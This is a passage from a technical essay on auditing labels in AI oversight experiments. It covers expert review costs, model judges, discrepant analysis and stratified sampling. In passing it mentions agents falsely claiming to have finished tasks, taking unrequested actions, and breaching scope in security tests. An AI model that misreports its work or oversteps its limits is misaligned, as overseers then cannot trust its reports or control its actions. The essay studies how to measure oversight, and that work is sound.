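| *AgentHorizon* | 3.15 | 3,150 | $63,000 | $315,000 |

The figures from Sun and colleagues and *AgentHorizon* are the closest guides for pass-or-fail verdicts on computer use, but they differ by a factor of four. Episode length is one likely reason. Sun and colleagues' episodes have at most 100 steps, while the median in *AgentHorizon* is 121. A reviewer of a long episode cannot rely on the final screen. In one 115-step recording, the person was asked to draw a logo with a triangle but drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it as requested. Reviewers also have to look for unrequested actions, such as a message posted to a company-wide channel, which can occur anywhere in the record.

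Expertise affects the cost even more. Trained annotators without specialist knowledge can be cheap. *TRACER* (2026) paid them 50 yuan an hour, about $7. But METR needed maintainers of the software, found them through unsolicited emails, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. Its four maintainers covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For some tasks, the limit is the number of qualified people willing to help. Sandwiching makes this worse because the reviewers must be able to judge work that the overseers cannot, and fewer people can do so as agents improve.

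### How much of the review can models do?

A model's verdict costs far less than an expert's. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 judged episodes for about $0.40 each. On the harder part of the collection, however, it rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 72% of the successes.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges and found that their most common mistake was accepting unfinished work, often because the agent's closing message claimed success. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the models tended to fail on the same episodes. Newer models may do better, but replacing checker verdicts with model verdicts could exchange one set of errors on hard episodes for another.

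Most projects therefore combine models with people. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation with supporting evidence. Two people then read the complete record of every failed episode and chose the final labels. This saves drafting time but little reading time. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels. But both had seen the same draft, so some of that agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

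The changes of mind among Rosset and colleagues' annotators are open to a similar doubt. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved towards the AI verifier's verdict. The annotator's examples suggest that many were real corrections, but people who merely deferred to the verifier would produce the same pattern. Two precautions would help:

- Reviewers can record a verdict before seeing the model's analysis, as these annotators and OpenAI's engineers did, and the experimenter can keep both verdicts.
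- The experimenter can include some analyses that are deliberately wrong and count how often reviewers accept them.

Letting a model decide what people don't need to read can save more time, but nobody then sees what the model missed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* compares an AI auditor's findings with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The auditor clearly identified 14 of them. Reviewers separately checked 56 serious findings from several benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%. People who read only what such an auditor flags would spend some of their time on false alarms and leave about a third of the problems in place.

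In an oversight experiment, the model that helps the reviewers should also not be closely related to the model that assists the overseers, because mistakes the two models share would favour the assisted arm.

### Better labels or more episodes?

Full review is easiest to justify for a small experiment on hard episodes whose result will decide whether people rely on an oversight method. Reviewers need to label each episode only once, however many overseers judge it. Suppose an experiment has 200 episodes and two arms, and five overseers in each arm spend half an hour on every episode. The overseers work 1,000 hours in total, and three reviewers working at the same pace add 300. If reviewers earn $100 an hour and overseers $20, the review costs $30,000 and the overseers cost $20,000. The review is expensive, but the expense is proportionate to an important decision.

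Running more episodes would not correct for bad labels in such an experiment. On the hard episodes in the earlier example with independent errors, the gain measured with the checker's labels is 8 percentage points instead of 20. With 200 episodes per arm and one judgement on each, the standard error of the measured gain is about 5 points, so the 12-point shortfall caused by the labels is more than twice the standard error.

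The counterargument is that many experiments are not like this. If only a fifth of the episodes are hard, as in the full 1,000-episode example, wrong labels reduce the measured gain by 2.4 points. With 200 episodes per arm, the standard error is about 3.4 points, and random variation remains the larger problem up to about 400 episodes per arm. Below that number, an experimenter may learn more by paying for more episodes or overseers, particularly in an exploratory study that will drop most of the methods it tries. Expert labels also contain errors, so some of the money spent on them buys no improvement.

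In a large mixed experiment, full review is also inefficient because most of the reviewers' time goes to routine episodes, where few verdicts are wrong. The earlier example has 76 wrong verdicts, 16 on the 800 routine episodes and 60 on the 200 hard ones. If three reviewers each spend half an hour on every episode, the routine episodes take up 1,200 of the 1,500 hours.

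## Is it enough to re-audit the disputed episodes?

It depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Reviewing only the episodes where the overseer and the checker differ makes overseers look more accurate than they are. But to find out which of two arms is more accurate, experts may only need to review the episodes where the arms differ.

A common way to save experts' time is to send them only the episodes where the overseer and checker disagree, and to accept the checker's verdict on the rest. Because verdicts are pass or fail, one of the two must be wrong in every disputed episode. But this method misses any episodes where both are wrong.

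### An automatic judge on OSWorld

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic judge called Behavior Judge. An agent attempts a task several times. One model turns the screenshots and actions from each attempt into a short account of what the agent changed, and another compares the accounts and picks the best attempt. The judge's accuracy is the share of tasks on which it picks a successful attempt, since it doesn't give pass or fail verdicts.

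The test used ten attempts at each OSWorld task. On 159 tasks, the benchmark's scripts had passed at least one attempt and failed at least one, so the judge's choice mattered. According to the scripts, 78.4% of its picks were successes. People then inspected the 35 tasks on which the script had failed the judge's pick. They agreed with the script on 12 and with the judge on 23, which raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. (These counts give 78.0% and 92.5%, a small mismatch that the paper does not explain.)

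The 23 reversals are further evidence that OSWorld's scripts reject good work, as Cui and colleagues also found. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not report inspecting the other 124 picks, which the scripts had passed. In eight of the 12 confirmed failures, the written account of the attempt contained a false detail, and in one example it missed the minus sign on a number. If a script had also failed to check such a number, it would have passed the attempt, and nobody would have inspected the attempt afterward.

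False passes are probably rare here, since Cui and colleagues found none in their OSWorld-Verified review. If 2% of the 124 picks were false passes, the judge's accuracy would be about 91%. The share could be higher, though, because a judge that chooses the most convincing of ten attempts may pick the rare failure that looks like a success.

The 23 reversals also raise the agent's success rate on all 361 tasks from 69.9% to 76.3%. About 74 tasks on which the scripts failed all ten attempts still count as failures in the corrected rate. A script that accepts only one solution could have rejected good work on some of these tasks too, so the corrected success rate may be too low even if the judge's corrected accuracy is too high.

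### What happens to shared errors

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 episodes and agrees with the checker on 850. Experts review the 150 disputes and side with the overseer on 90. The experimenter counts those 90 and all 850 agreements as correct, and reports 94.0% accuracy for the overseer. But suppose 4% of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

| Episodes | Number | Counted as correct after the review | Overseer really correct |
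|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and checker agree, both right | 816 | 816 | 816 |
| Overseer and checker agree, both wrong | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| They differ, overseer right | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| They differ, checker right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 906 |

The overseer's true accuracy is 90.6%. The checker also looks more accurate than it is, because the review finds only 90 of the checker's 124 errors.

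The corrected figure can still be more accurate than the uncorrected one. Let *S* be the number of shared errors and *D* the number of disputes that experts decide in the overseer's favour. The corrected count of right judgements is too high by *S*, and the uncorrected count is too low by *D* − *S*. Correction therefore improves the estimate only if *S* is less than half of *D*. In the example, *S* is 34 and half of *D* is 45, so the estimate goes from 5.6 percentage points too low to 3.4 too high.

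Resolving disputes can only raise the overseer's score, so the rise in accuracy is not by itself evidence that the checker was at fault. If the experimenter settled the 150 disputes by tossing a coin, accuracy would still rise from 85.0% to about 92.5%. Coin tosses on the 35 disputed OSWorld tasks would have raised the judge's accuracy to about 89%. The evidence against the scripts is what people saw in the 23 attempts.

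If only the disputed episodes are re-audited, an overseer loses points only for being wrong where the checker is right, so one who copied every checker verdict would still score 100%.

Re-auditing only the disputed episodes can also distort a comparison if the experimenter corrects each arm's score using only that arm's disputes with the checker. In the earlier 1,000-episode example with independent errors, assistance raised true accuracy by 4.0 points, but the gain was 1.6 points when scored by the checker and 2.8 after correcting each arm separately. Errors shared with the checker go uncorrected, which inflates the unaided arm's score more because it has about 25 of them, against about 13 for the assisted arm. In the example where an assistant persuaded overseers to accept the checker's mistakes, true accuracy fell by 3.6 points, but separate correction shows no change.

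### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s. New tests that amplify an infection's genetic material could detect chlamydia cases that the older method, growing the bacteria in cell culture, missed. Researchers who used culture as the reference counted these correct detections as false positives. Many therefore used discrepant analysis, in which they ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed, revised the reference results and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

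The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, gives a constructed example of how rechecking only the disputed cases can overstate a test's accuracy in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people. A perfect third test settles the nine disputes, eight in favour of the new test and one in favour of the old. The revised agreement is 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong on seven of the 211 people on whom they agree, so the new test is right on only 212 of the 220, or 96.4%.

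Six of those seven shared errors are missed cases of the disease, so the new test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is even more inflated. The revised results imply 97.8%, but the true figure is 86.3%. Oversight experiments could have the same problem. If the shared errors are mostly unfinished work that both the overseer and the checker accepted, re-auditing only the disputed episodes will overstate how well overseers catch failures, which is often what the experiment is meant to test.

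A published example is *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* (2009), which evaluates a test for two respiratory infections. After researchers retested the discordant specimens, sensitivity for one infection rose from 91% to 100%, and specificity (the share of uninfected specimens that test negative) rose from 96% to 100%. The table from before retesting contains 58 specimens and the one from after contains 57, so retesting may not be the only change.

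Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, argued that the method can overstate a new test's accuracy by clinically important amounts. Hadgu also objected in principle to letting a new test help decide who has the disease. This happens in discrepant analysis because the new test's results determine which reference results researchers re-examine. An overseer has the same influence when experts review only the checker verdicts that the overseer disputes.

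Others defended the practice in some circumstances. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) compared discrepant analysis with trusting culture in tests for chlamydia. For specificity, discrepant analysis produced a small bias, generally less than trusting culture did. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive. Hadgu disputed the favourable conclusion about specificity.

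Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) took a middle position in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. They showed that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but either the original or the revised estimate can be closer to the truth. To remove the bias, researchers must also test some of the specimens on which the first two tests agree.

Hawkins and colleagues' position fits oversight experiments best. If the checker's errors are mostly false fails that any attentive person would recognise, such as rejecting an acceptable file name, overseers will dispute nearly all of them and the corrected accuracy will be close to the truth. But if many of the errors are convincing false passes, correcting only the disputed episodes can make the accuracy estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. The disputes alone don't show which is the case.

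The FDA's guidance calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" and recommends reporting the original results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) follows this approach, reporting its investigation of the discrepancies without using it to recalculate the test's accuracy. An oversight experiment can do the same by publishing the overseers' original agreement with the checker alongside the experts' decisions on the disputed episodes.

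### Verification bias

Discrepant analysis is related to a wider problem, verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether a patient gets the definitive check. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that leaving unchecked patients out of the analysis biases the result. In the 1,000-episode example, leaving out the 850 unreviewed episodes gives the overseer an accuracy of 60.0%, since experts sided with it on 90 of the 150 they read. Assuming that the overseer was right on all 850 gives 94.0%. Its true accuracy is 90.6%.

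An early correction, by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, estimates what the missing checks would have shown. Among patients who tested positive, it assumes the disease is as common in those who weren't checked as in those who were, and it does the same for patients who tested negative. This works if the decision to check is effectively random among patients with the same test result. A review of disputes between overseer and checker breaks this condition because experts read every disputed episode and no agreed ones, so the 60.0% gives no information about the other 850 episodes.

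The remedy is to have experts also read a random sample of the agreed episodes. The FDA accepts a design that checks every dispute and a random sample of agreements, provided the calculation accounts for the different sampling rates. Dong and colleagues' audit likewise sampled episodes on which its two AI models agreed, but Gan and colleagues' review of WebArena-Lite covered only episodes marked as fails.

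Another weakness of corrected labels is that experts supply them for disputed episodes and the checker supplies the rest. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result had only a follow-up telephone call. The published accuracy treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients with negative results also had X-rays, and an estimate based on X-rays alone showed that the reliability of a negative result was lower than reported and below the 97% the researchers wanted. Experts may likewise apply stricter standards than a checker, so an experiment that mixes the two kinds of label has no single definition of success.

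### Comparing two arms on the same episodes

Reviewing disputes works much better when the experimenter wants the difference between two arms and both arms have judged the same episodes. If the arms give the same verdict on an episode, they are either both right or both wrong. The episode adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference, whatever the correct verdict is. If they give different pass-or-fail verdicts, exactly one is right. The difference in accuracy is therefore

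(*n*_A − *n*_B) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of episodes, *n*_A is the number on which only arm A is right, and *n*_B is the number on which only arm B is right.

Suppose the arms differ on 120 of 1,000 episodes, and experts find arm A right on 80 and arm B right on 40. Arm A is 4.0 percentage points more accurate. At the earlier rate of three half-hour reviews per episode, reviewing only the disputed episodes takes 180 hours, compared with 1,500 for all of them. The calculation doesn't use the checker's verdicts, so the checker's errors cannot affect the result.

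McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, also uses only the cases on which two methods differ. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* uses it to compare AI systems that search medical records. In the example, an 80 to 40 split of the 120 episodes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.9 to 6.1 points.

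The FDA's example confirms the arithmetic. The new test was right in eight of the nine disputes and the old test in one, a difference of seven, which matches the difference between their overall totals of 212 and 205 people classified correctly. Yet the FDA warns that resolving disputes shows which test is right more often but not how much more often. The warning is consistent with the arithmetic if "how much" means relative error rates. The disputes alone suggest that the old test makes eight times as many errors as the new one, but adding the seven people both tests got wrong brings the totals to 15 and eight, which is less than twice as many.

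For the same reason, the review can't fully separate skill at recognising completed work from skill at catching failures. It can show that arm A caught 30 more failures than arm B, but calculating the difference in detection rates requires the total number of failures, and some failures are in episodes that nobody reviewed.

If experts have already reviewed every episode where either arm disagreed with the checker, the experimenter does not need another review. When the two arms disagree, one of them must also disagree with the checker, so the experts have already read every episode that affects the comparison. The experimenter only has to apply each corrected label to both arms, instead of correcting each arm from its own disputes. In the earlier examples, this gives the true gain of 4.0 points and the true loss of 3.6.

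### What the comparison depends on

Both arms have to judge the same episodes, because the errors they share with the checker do not cancel if the episodes are entirely separate. Different people have to judge an episode in each arm, since anyone who judged it twice would remember it. Each person can still work in both arms, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did, if others judge the same sets of episodes with the conditions swapped.

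Reviewers should judge each episode without knowing either arm's verdict or which arm had an assistant. Even then, their standards can favour one arm. If assistance mainly makes overseers stricter, the overseers in arm A will have failed most of the 120 episodes and those in arm B will have passed them. Reviewers who tend to accept borderline work will then favour arm B. The experimenter should decide how to treat borderline work before the review starts.

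The reviewers also have to be reliable on the disputed episodes, which are likely to be harder than average. If they are wrong at random on 20% of the 120 episodes, they will credit arm A with about 72 and arm B with about 48, and the measured advantage will fall from 4.0 points to 2.4. Reviewers who tend to miss the same errors as the assistant could reverse the result.

An experiment can still support a conclusion when some episodes have no single correct verdict. Suppose reviewers credit arm A with 72 of the 120 and arm B with 33, and cannot settle the other 15. Arm A leads by 5.4 points if all 15 go to A and by 2.4 if they all go to B, so the ambiguity does not affect which arm is better.

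For a re-audit of the disputed episodes to be enough, the experimenter must also be interested only in the difference between the arms' scores, not in the scores themselves. A four-point advantage could mean 94% against 90%, or 64% against 60%. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task and overseers in both arms believe it, both arms have failed at oversight, but the episode doesn't change the difference between them. To find out whether either arm is good enough to rely on, experts have to read some of the episodes on which the arms agree.

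### Several overseers per episode

If several people in each arm judge every episode, the simplest approach is to take a majority vote within each arm and review the episodes on which the two votes disagree. This compares the accuracy of the majority votes, which can differ from the accuracy of the average overseer.

To compare average overseers, let *a* and *b* be the shares of overseers in arms A and B who passed an episode. Each episode scores *a* − *b* if the agent did the task and *b* − *a* if it did not, and arm A's advantage is the average score over all episodes. For instance, if four of five overseers in arm A passed an episode and two of five in arm B did, the episode scores 0.4 if the agent did the task and −0.4 if it did not. An episode scores zero only when the two shares are equal.

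With more overseers per arm, the arms have equal shares on fewer episodes, so this method saves less work. In the earlier 1,000-episode example, if errors are independent, the arms would differ on about 164 episodes with one overseer each, and their shares would differ on about 444 with five each. The number would probably be lower in practice, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same episodes.

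Many of these differences are small, but ignoring them is risky. If the arms differ by one overseer in five on each of 200 unreviewed episodes, those episodes could together move the result by up to four points in either direction. The experimenter can instead have experts read every episode with a large difference and a random sample of those with small ones. With three or more arms, experts have to consider every episode where any two arms' shares differ, and the experimenter can then use their verdicts for every comparison between two arms.

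## How should a stratified audit be drawn and analysed?

In a stratified audit, experts re-verify a random sample of episodes from each of several groups, and the experimenter weights their findings back to the whole set. This avoids the bias of auditing only disputes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep the checker's verdict and the overseer's verdict on every episode, including the ones that experts will review.
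2. Sort the episodes into groups by the checker's verdict, by whether the overseer agreed with it, and by a marker of difficulty or ambiguity chosen in advance.
3. Decide how many episodes to review in each group, and pick them at random.
4. Have experts judge those episodes without seeing the checker's verdict, the overseer's verdict or the group.
5. Weight each group's result by that group's share of all episodes.

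The marker could be the number of steps in the episode, or a rating of the instruction's ambiguity by someone who hasn't seen the agent's work. A poor marker makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias the estimate, because episodes are chosen at random within each group. The overseers' verdicts become available only during the experiment, but they can still be used to sort episodes if the experimenter fixes the sorting rule beforehand and forms the groups before any expert judges an episode.

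Episodes in every group need some chance of selection, including routine episodes on which the overseer and the checker agree. If experts review none of these, the experimenter has to assume an error rate for what is often the largest group.

Three two-way splits give eight groups, so 200 reviews would leave only 25 for each. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a software library for such audits and advise having about 50 labels per group before using the usual confidence interval formulas. With a small budget, merging groups is better.

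### The estimate

The estimate starts from the overseer's agreement with the checker over all episodes and adds the weighted average correction that the experts found. The correction for an episode is +1 if the overseer was right and the checker wrong, −1 if both were wrong, and 0 if the checker was right. In symbols,

estimated accuracy = *M* + Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) *c*ₕ,

where *M* is the share of all *N* episodes on which the overseer agreed with the checker, *N*ₕ is the number of episodes in group *h*, *c*ₕ is the average correction among the episodes that experts reviewed in that group, and the sum runs over all groups.

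The table applies this to the earlier experiment with 800 routine and 200 hard episodes, where unaided overseers' errors were independent of the checker's. The overseer agrees with the checker on 85.4% of episodes and is correct on 88.0%. Experts review 50 episodes in each of four groups, with passes and fails combined. The findings are close to what one would expect on average.

| Group | Episodes | What experts find in 50 reviews | Average correction | Effect on accuracy (points) |
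|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, overseer and checker agree | 746 | Both wrong on 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Routine, they differ | 54 | Overseer right on 14 | +0.28 | +1.5 |
| Hard, overseer and checker agree | 108 | Both wrong on 11 | −0.22 | −2.4 |
| Hard, they differ | 92 | Overseer right on 20 | +0.40 | +3.7 |
| All | 1,000 | | | +2.8 |

The weighted estimate of the overseer's accuracy is 85.4 + 2.8 = 88.2%. Without weights it would be 61.5% (123 of the 200 reviewed episodes), which is too low because disputed episodes make up half of the sample but less than 15% of the whole set. The same reviews give a checker error rate of 7.6%, after weighting the share of checker errors in each group.

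The stratified audit is also more precise than a simple random sample of the same size. If experts reviewed 200 episodes drawn at random from the whole set and the experimenter ignored the checker, the standard error of the overseer's accuracy would be about 2.3 percentage points. Using those reviews to correct the checker-based score would reduce it to 1.9 points, and sampling 50 episodes from each group instead would reduce it to about 1.0.

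### Two-phase sampling and prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling, or double sampling. They take a cheap measurement on a large sample, then an expensive one on a smaller sample chosen using the first results. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* credits Jerzy Neyman with a theory of it. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, describes a 1946 version by Hansen and Hurwitz for postal surveys, in which interviewers visited a subsample of the non-respondents, whose answers represented the rest. In an oversight experiment, the checker's verdicts are the cheap measurement and the experts' verdicts are the expensive one.

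Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues gave this approach a more recent name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Their method averages a model's predictions over a large set of cases, then subtracts the average prediction error measured on a small set with trusted labels. They acknowledge that for an average this is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval but don't make it invalid. In the audit, the "prediction" is that the overseer is right whenever the overseer agrees with the checker.

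In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) extended the method to groups fixed in advance. They reason that an automatic judge may reliably mark an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. When reliability varies across question types, measuring the judge's error separately for each type gives a tighter estimate. Corrections can add noise if the automatic verdicts are misleading enough, so their method adjusts the verdicts' weight in each group.

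Most of the benefit may come from the grouping. In the table, every episode in a group has the same agreement value, so the corrected estimate equals a weighted average of the experts' verdicts. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in simulated audits of existing human judgements of AI answers. With answers sorted into ten bands by automatic score, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by only 1.0% to 5.3%. But too many bands can make estimates less accurate. In one dataset, ten bands for each type of task left 30 of 40 groups with only two labels each, and five bands gave more accurate estimates.

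The correction adds more when several overseers judge each episode, because one expert verdict corrects all their scores. If a share *m* of them agree with the checker and experts find the checker wrong, the share scored as right changes from *m* to 1 − *m*, a correction of 1 − 2*m*.

Merad and colleagues tested the approach on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI systems that experts had labelled for security risk. An AI judge rated 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts had labelled 52.5% risky. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the true rate from those 100 and the judge's verdicts. The resulting confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, and far more often than intervals based on the judge alone.

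### How many episodes from each group?

The usual answer is Neyman allocation, which Neyman published in 1934. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Tchuprow had derived it in 1923. It gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed budget by sampling more from groups that are large, varied or cheap to review. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, states the rule with costs included. The number of reviews in group *h* should be proportional to

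*N*ₕ*S*ₕ / √*C*ₕ,

where *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the quantity being estimated and *C*ₕ is the cost of one review. If the quantity is whether the checker is wrong, and it is wrong on a share *p* of the group, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the running example, the checker is wrong on 2% of the 800 routine episodes and 30% of the 200 hard ones, so the standard deviations are 0.14 and about 0.46. If every review costs the same, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. That product is 800 × 0.14 = 112 for the routine episodes and 200 × 0.46 ≈ 92 for the hard ones, so 200 reviews should cover 110 routine episodes and 90 hard ones.

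| How the 200 episodes are chosen | Routine | Hard | Standard error, overall error rate (points) | Standard error, hard group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 160 | about 40 | 1.9 | about 7.2 |
| In proportion to group size | 160 | 40 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Halfway between proportional and Neyman | 135 | 65 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Neyman allocation | 110 | 90 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

These figures ignore the finite-population correction, which reduces the standard error when experts review a large part of a group. If the experimenter cares only about these 1,000 labels, the correction applies, and Neyman allocation gives standard errors of about 1.2 points overall and 3.6 points in the hard group. The uncorrected figures are better for judging how the checker would do on similar future episodes.

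Neyman allocation improves the overall estimate only modestly, but it improves the estimate for hard episodes more. Proportional sampling would need about 280 reviews to match Neyman allocation's overall precision and 450 to match its precision on hard episodes, which produce the whole difference between the arms.

Even 90 reviews are too few to correct the measured gain of 8 points accurately by dividing it by the shrinkage factor 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the checker's estimated error rate on hard episodes. With 90 reviews, the 95% interval for *e* is about 20% to 40%, so the corrected gain could be anywhere from 14 to 38 points, when the true gain is 20. With 40 reviews, it could be anywhere from 12 to 69. The experimenter should instead apply the experts' labels directly to each arm's verdicts, which also avoids having to assume independence.

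Differences in review time change the allocation less than proportionally, because the allocation depends on the square root of review time. Suppose a routine episode takes 15 minutes to review and a hard one takes an hour. Reviewing 110 routine episodes and 90 hard ones then takes 117.5 hours. Adjusting the allocation for review time would use the same hours for about 178 routine episodes and 73 hard ones, which reduces the overall standard error only from 1.44 to 1.36 points.

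### When the error rates are guesses

Neyman allocation requires the error rate in each group, which the audit is meant to find out, so an experimenter has to guess. Confident guesses can make the result worse. If the experimenter in the example expects an error rate of 0.1% on routine episodes instead of 2%, the formula assigns those episodes only 43 of the 200 reviews. The overall standard error rises to about 1.9 points, no better than with a simple random sample.

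Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. They used an automatic judge's confidence to decide where to collect human labels for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced the mean squared error by 49.5% for one system and increased it by 71.7% for another. The judge was almost certain about the second system's highest-scoring answers, so the formula cut that group's labels from 25 to five. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the human labels in that group varied much more than the judge's confidence implied.

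The halfway allocation in the table is a sensible compromise. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018) reports that France's statistics office commonly uses it in business surveys. It works because precision changes very little near the optimum. In the example, it loses less than 0.1 points of overall precision compared with Neyman allocation, and it is less sensitive to errors in the guesses that Neyman allocation relies on. Setting a minimum number of reviews in every group further protects against such errors.

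Newer methods choose individual episodes instead of setting a number for each group. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give cases a higher chance of being labelled when a model is uncertain about them, then account for those chances in the analysis. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that the estimates can become very noisy when the uncertainty scores are poor, and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a smooth sampling rule from the data.

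These methods may not be worth the added complexity for an oversight experiment. Liu and colleagues adapted the cautious method to their 19 systems. It was more accurate than the same method with uniform sampling for 18 of them, but more accurate than proportional sampling within score bands for only four. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human labels.

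### Auditing for a comparison between arms

The best allocation also depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. Liu and colleagues found that uneven sampling improved the individual estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but simulated audits that used it identified the best system slightly less often than those that used proportional sampling (97.2% compared with 99.1%).

To compare two arms on the same episodes, experts should first review all the episodes on which the arms differ. In the earlier example there are 120 of these, so a budget of 200 reviews leaves 80 for a random sample of the other 880. The difference in accuracy between the arms then has no sampling error for this set of episodes. If both arms are right on about 90% of the 880, the sample estimates each arm's own accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points.

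### The ScopeBench audit

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used a small stratified audit to test an automatic judge. The benchmark measures whether agents doing security tests stay within the limits in their instructions. A program proves some violations, and an AI judge checks the remaining episodes for others. The judge flagged 331 of these 1,213 episodes and cleared the other 882.

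One expert then labelled 50 flagged and 50 cleared episodes, without seeing the agent's identity or the automatic verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged episodes as violations and found none among the cleared ones. In the raw sample, the judge had cleared 50 of the 64 episodes without a violation, or 78%. But flagged episodes make up half of the sample and only 27% of the full set of 1,213. After re-weighting, Caldwell and colleagues report that the judge correctly clears 90.5% of episodes without a violation. Re-weighting also lowers the estimated share of episodes with violations from 36% to about 20%.

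The equal split was a good choice. A proportional sample would have included only about 27 flagged episodes, too few to measure false alarms well. If the judge had missed violations in 2% of the cleared episodes, Neyman allocation would have split the 100 reviews 55 to 45.

The reported 100% detection rate is uncertain because the audit checked only 50 of the 882 cleared episodes. Finding no violations in those 50 is consistent, at the 95% level, with about 50 missed violations among all 882, in which case the judge would have caught only about 83% of violations. Caldwell and colleagues include the audit's uncertainty in the intervals around their adjusted results.

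Some of the judge's apparent false alarms may be on episodes where experts disagree. Five people labelled each episode in a separate set of 100. They were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Measured against the majority label, the judge gave nine false alarms, eight of them on episodes where one or two people had also seen a violation. The 14 flags that the expert rejected in the blinded audit may include similar cases, but with only one expert there is no way to tell. A second expert could label a random part of each half of the sample, rather than only the 14 rejected flags, because rechecking those alone could only make the judge look better.

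### Rare errors in large groups

The same weakness affects the 746 routine episodes on which the overseer and checker agree. In the example, experts reviewed 50 of them and found no shared errors. The standard formula therefore treats this group as having no variation and gives a standard error of about 1.0 point for the overseer's accuracy. But finding no errors in 50 reviews is consistent with up to about 42 shared errors in the group, which would lower the overseer's accuracy by 4.2 points. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample, would also miss this possibility because redrawing from reviews without errors can never produce an error.

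The experimenter should report an exact upper limit on the checker's error rate for any group where experts find few or no errors. If that limit is too high to support the conclusion, experts would need to review more episodes from that group, although this is tedious and will mostly confirm the checker's verdicts.

A single error in such a group also has a large effect. Each of the 50 reviewed episodes represents about 15 others, so one shared error would lower the estimated accuracy by 1.5 points. Experts should apply the same scrutiny to all 50 episodes, rather than investigating only the one with the error until someone finds a reason to dismiss it.

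### Decisions made after seeing the labels

An experimenter who sees where the experts found errors can redraw the groups to make an arm look better or worse. Fixing the groups in advance prevents this. The estimated error rate can also be biased if the number of further reviews depends on early results. Suppose experts review 20 episodes from a large group with a true error rate of 2%, and review another 100 only if they find an error. If the experimenter pools all the labels, the estimate will average about 0.9%. This is too low because the estimate stays at zero when the first 20 episodes contain no errors, but further reviews tend to lower it when it starts too high.

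Liu and colleagues measured the effect by using early labels to decide where to collect the rest. Pooling all the labels biased some estimates by up to 1.8 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

An audit can still be valid if its plan changes partway through. One option is to count the early episodes as they are and use only the later random sample to estimate the rest of the group. This removes the bias, but in Liu and colleagues' simplest comparison it increased the mean squared error by about 19%. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) gives another method. It works for large samples if the researcher specifies in advance how each round's results will determine the next round, and if every case has a fixed minimum chance of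 selection in every round. For an audit of 200 episodes, it is simpler to fix the sample sizes at the start.

### Imperfect experts

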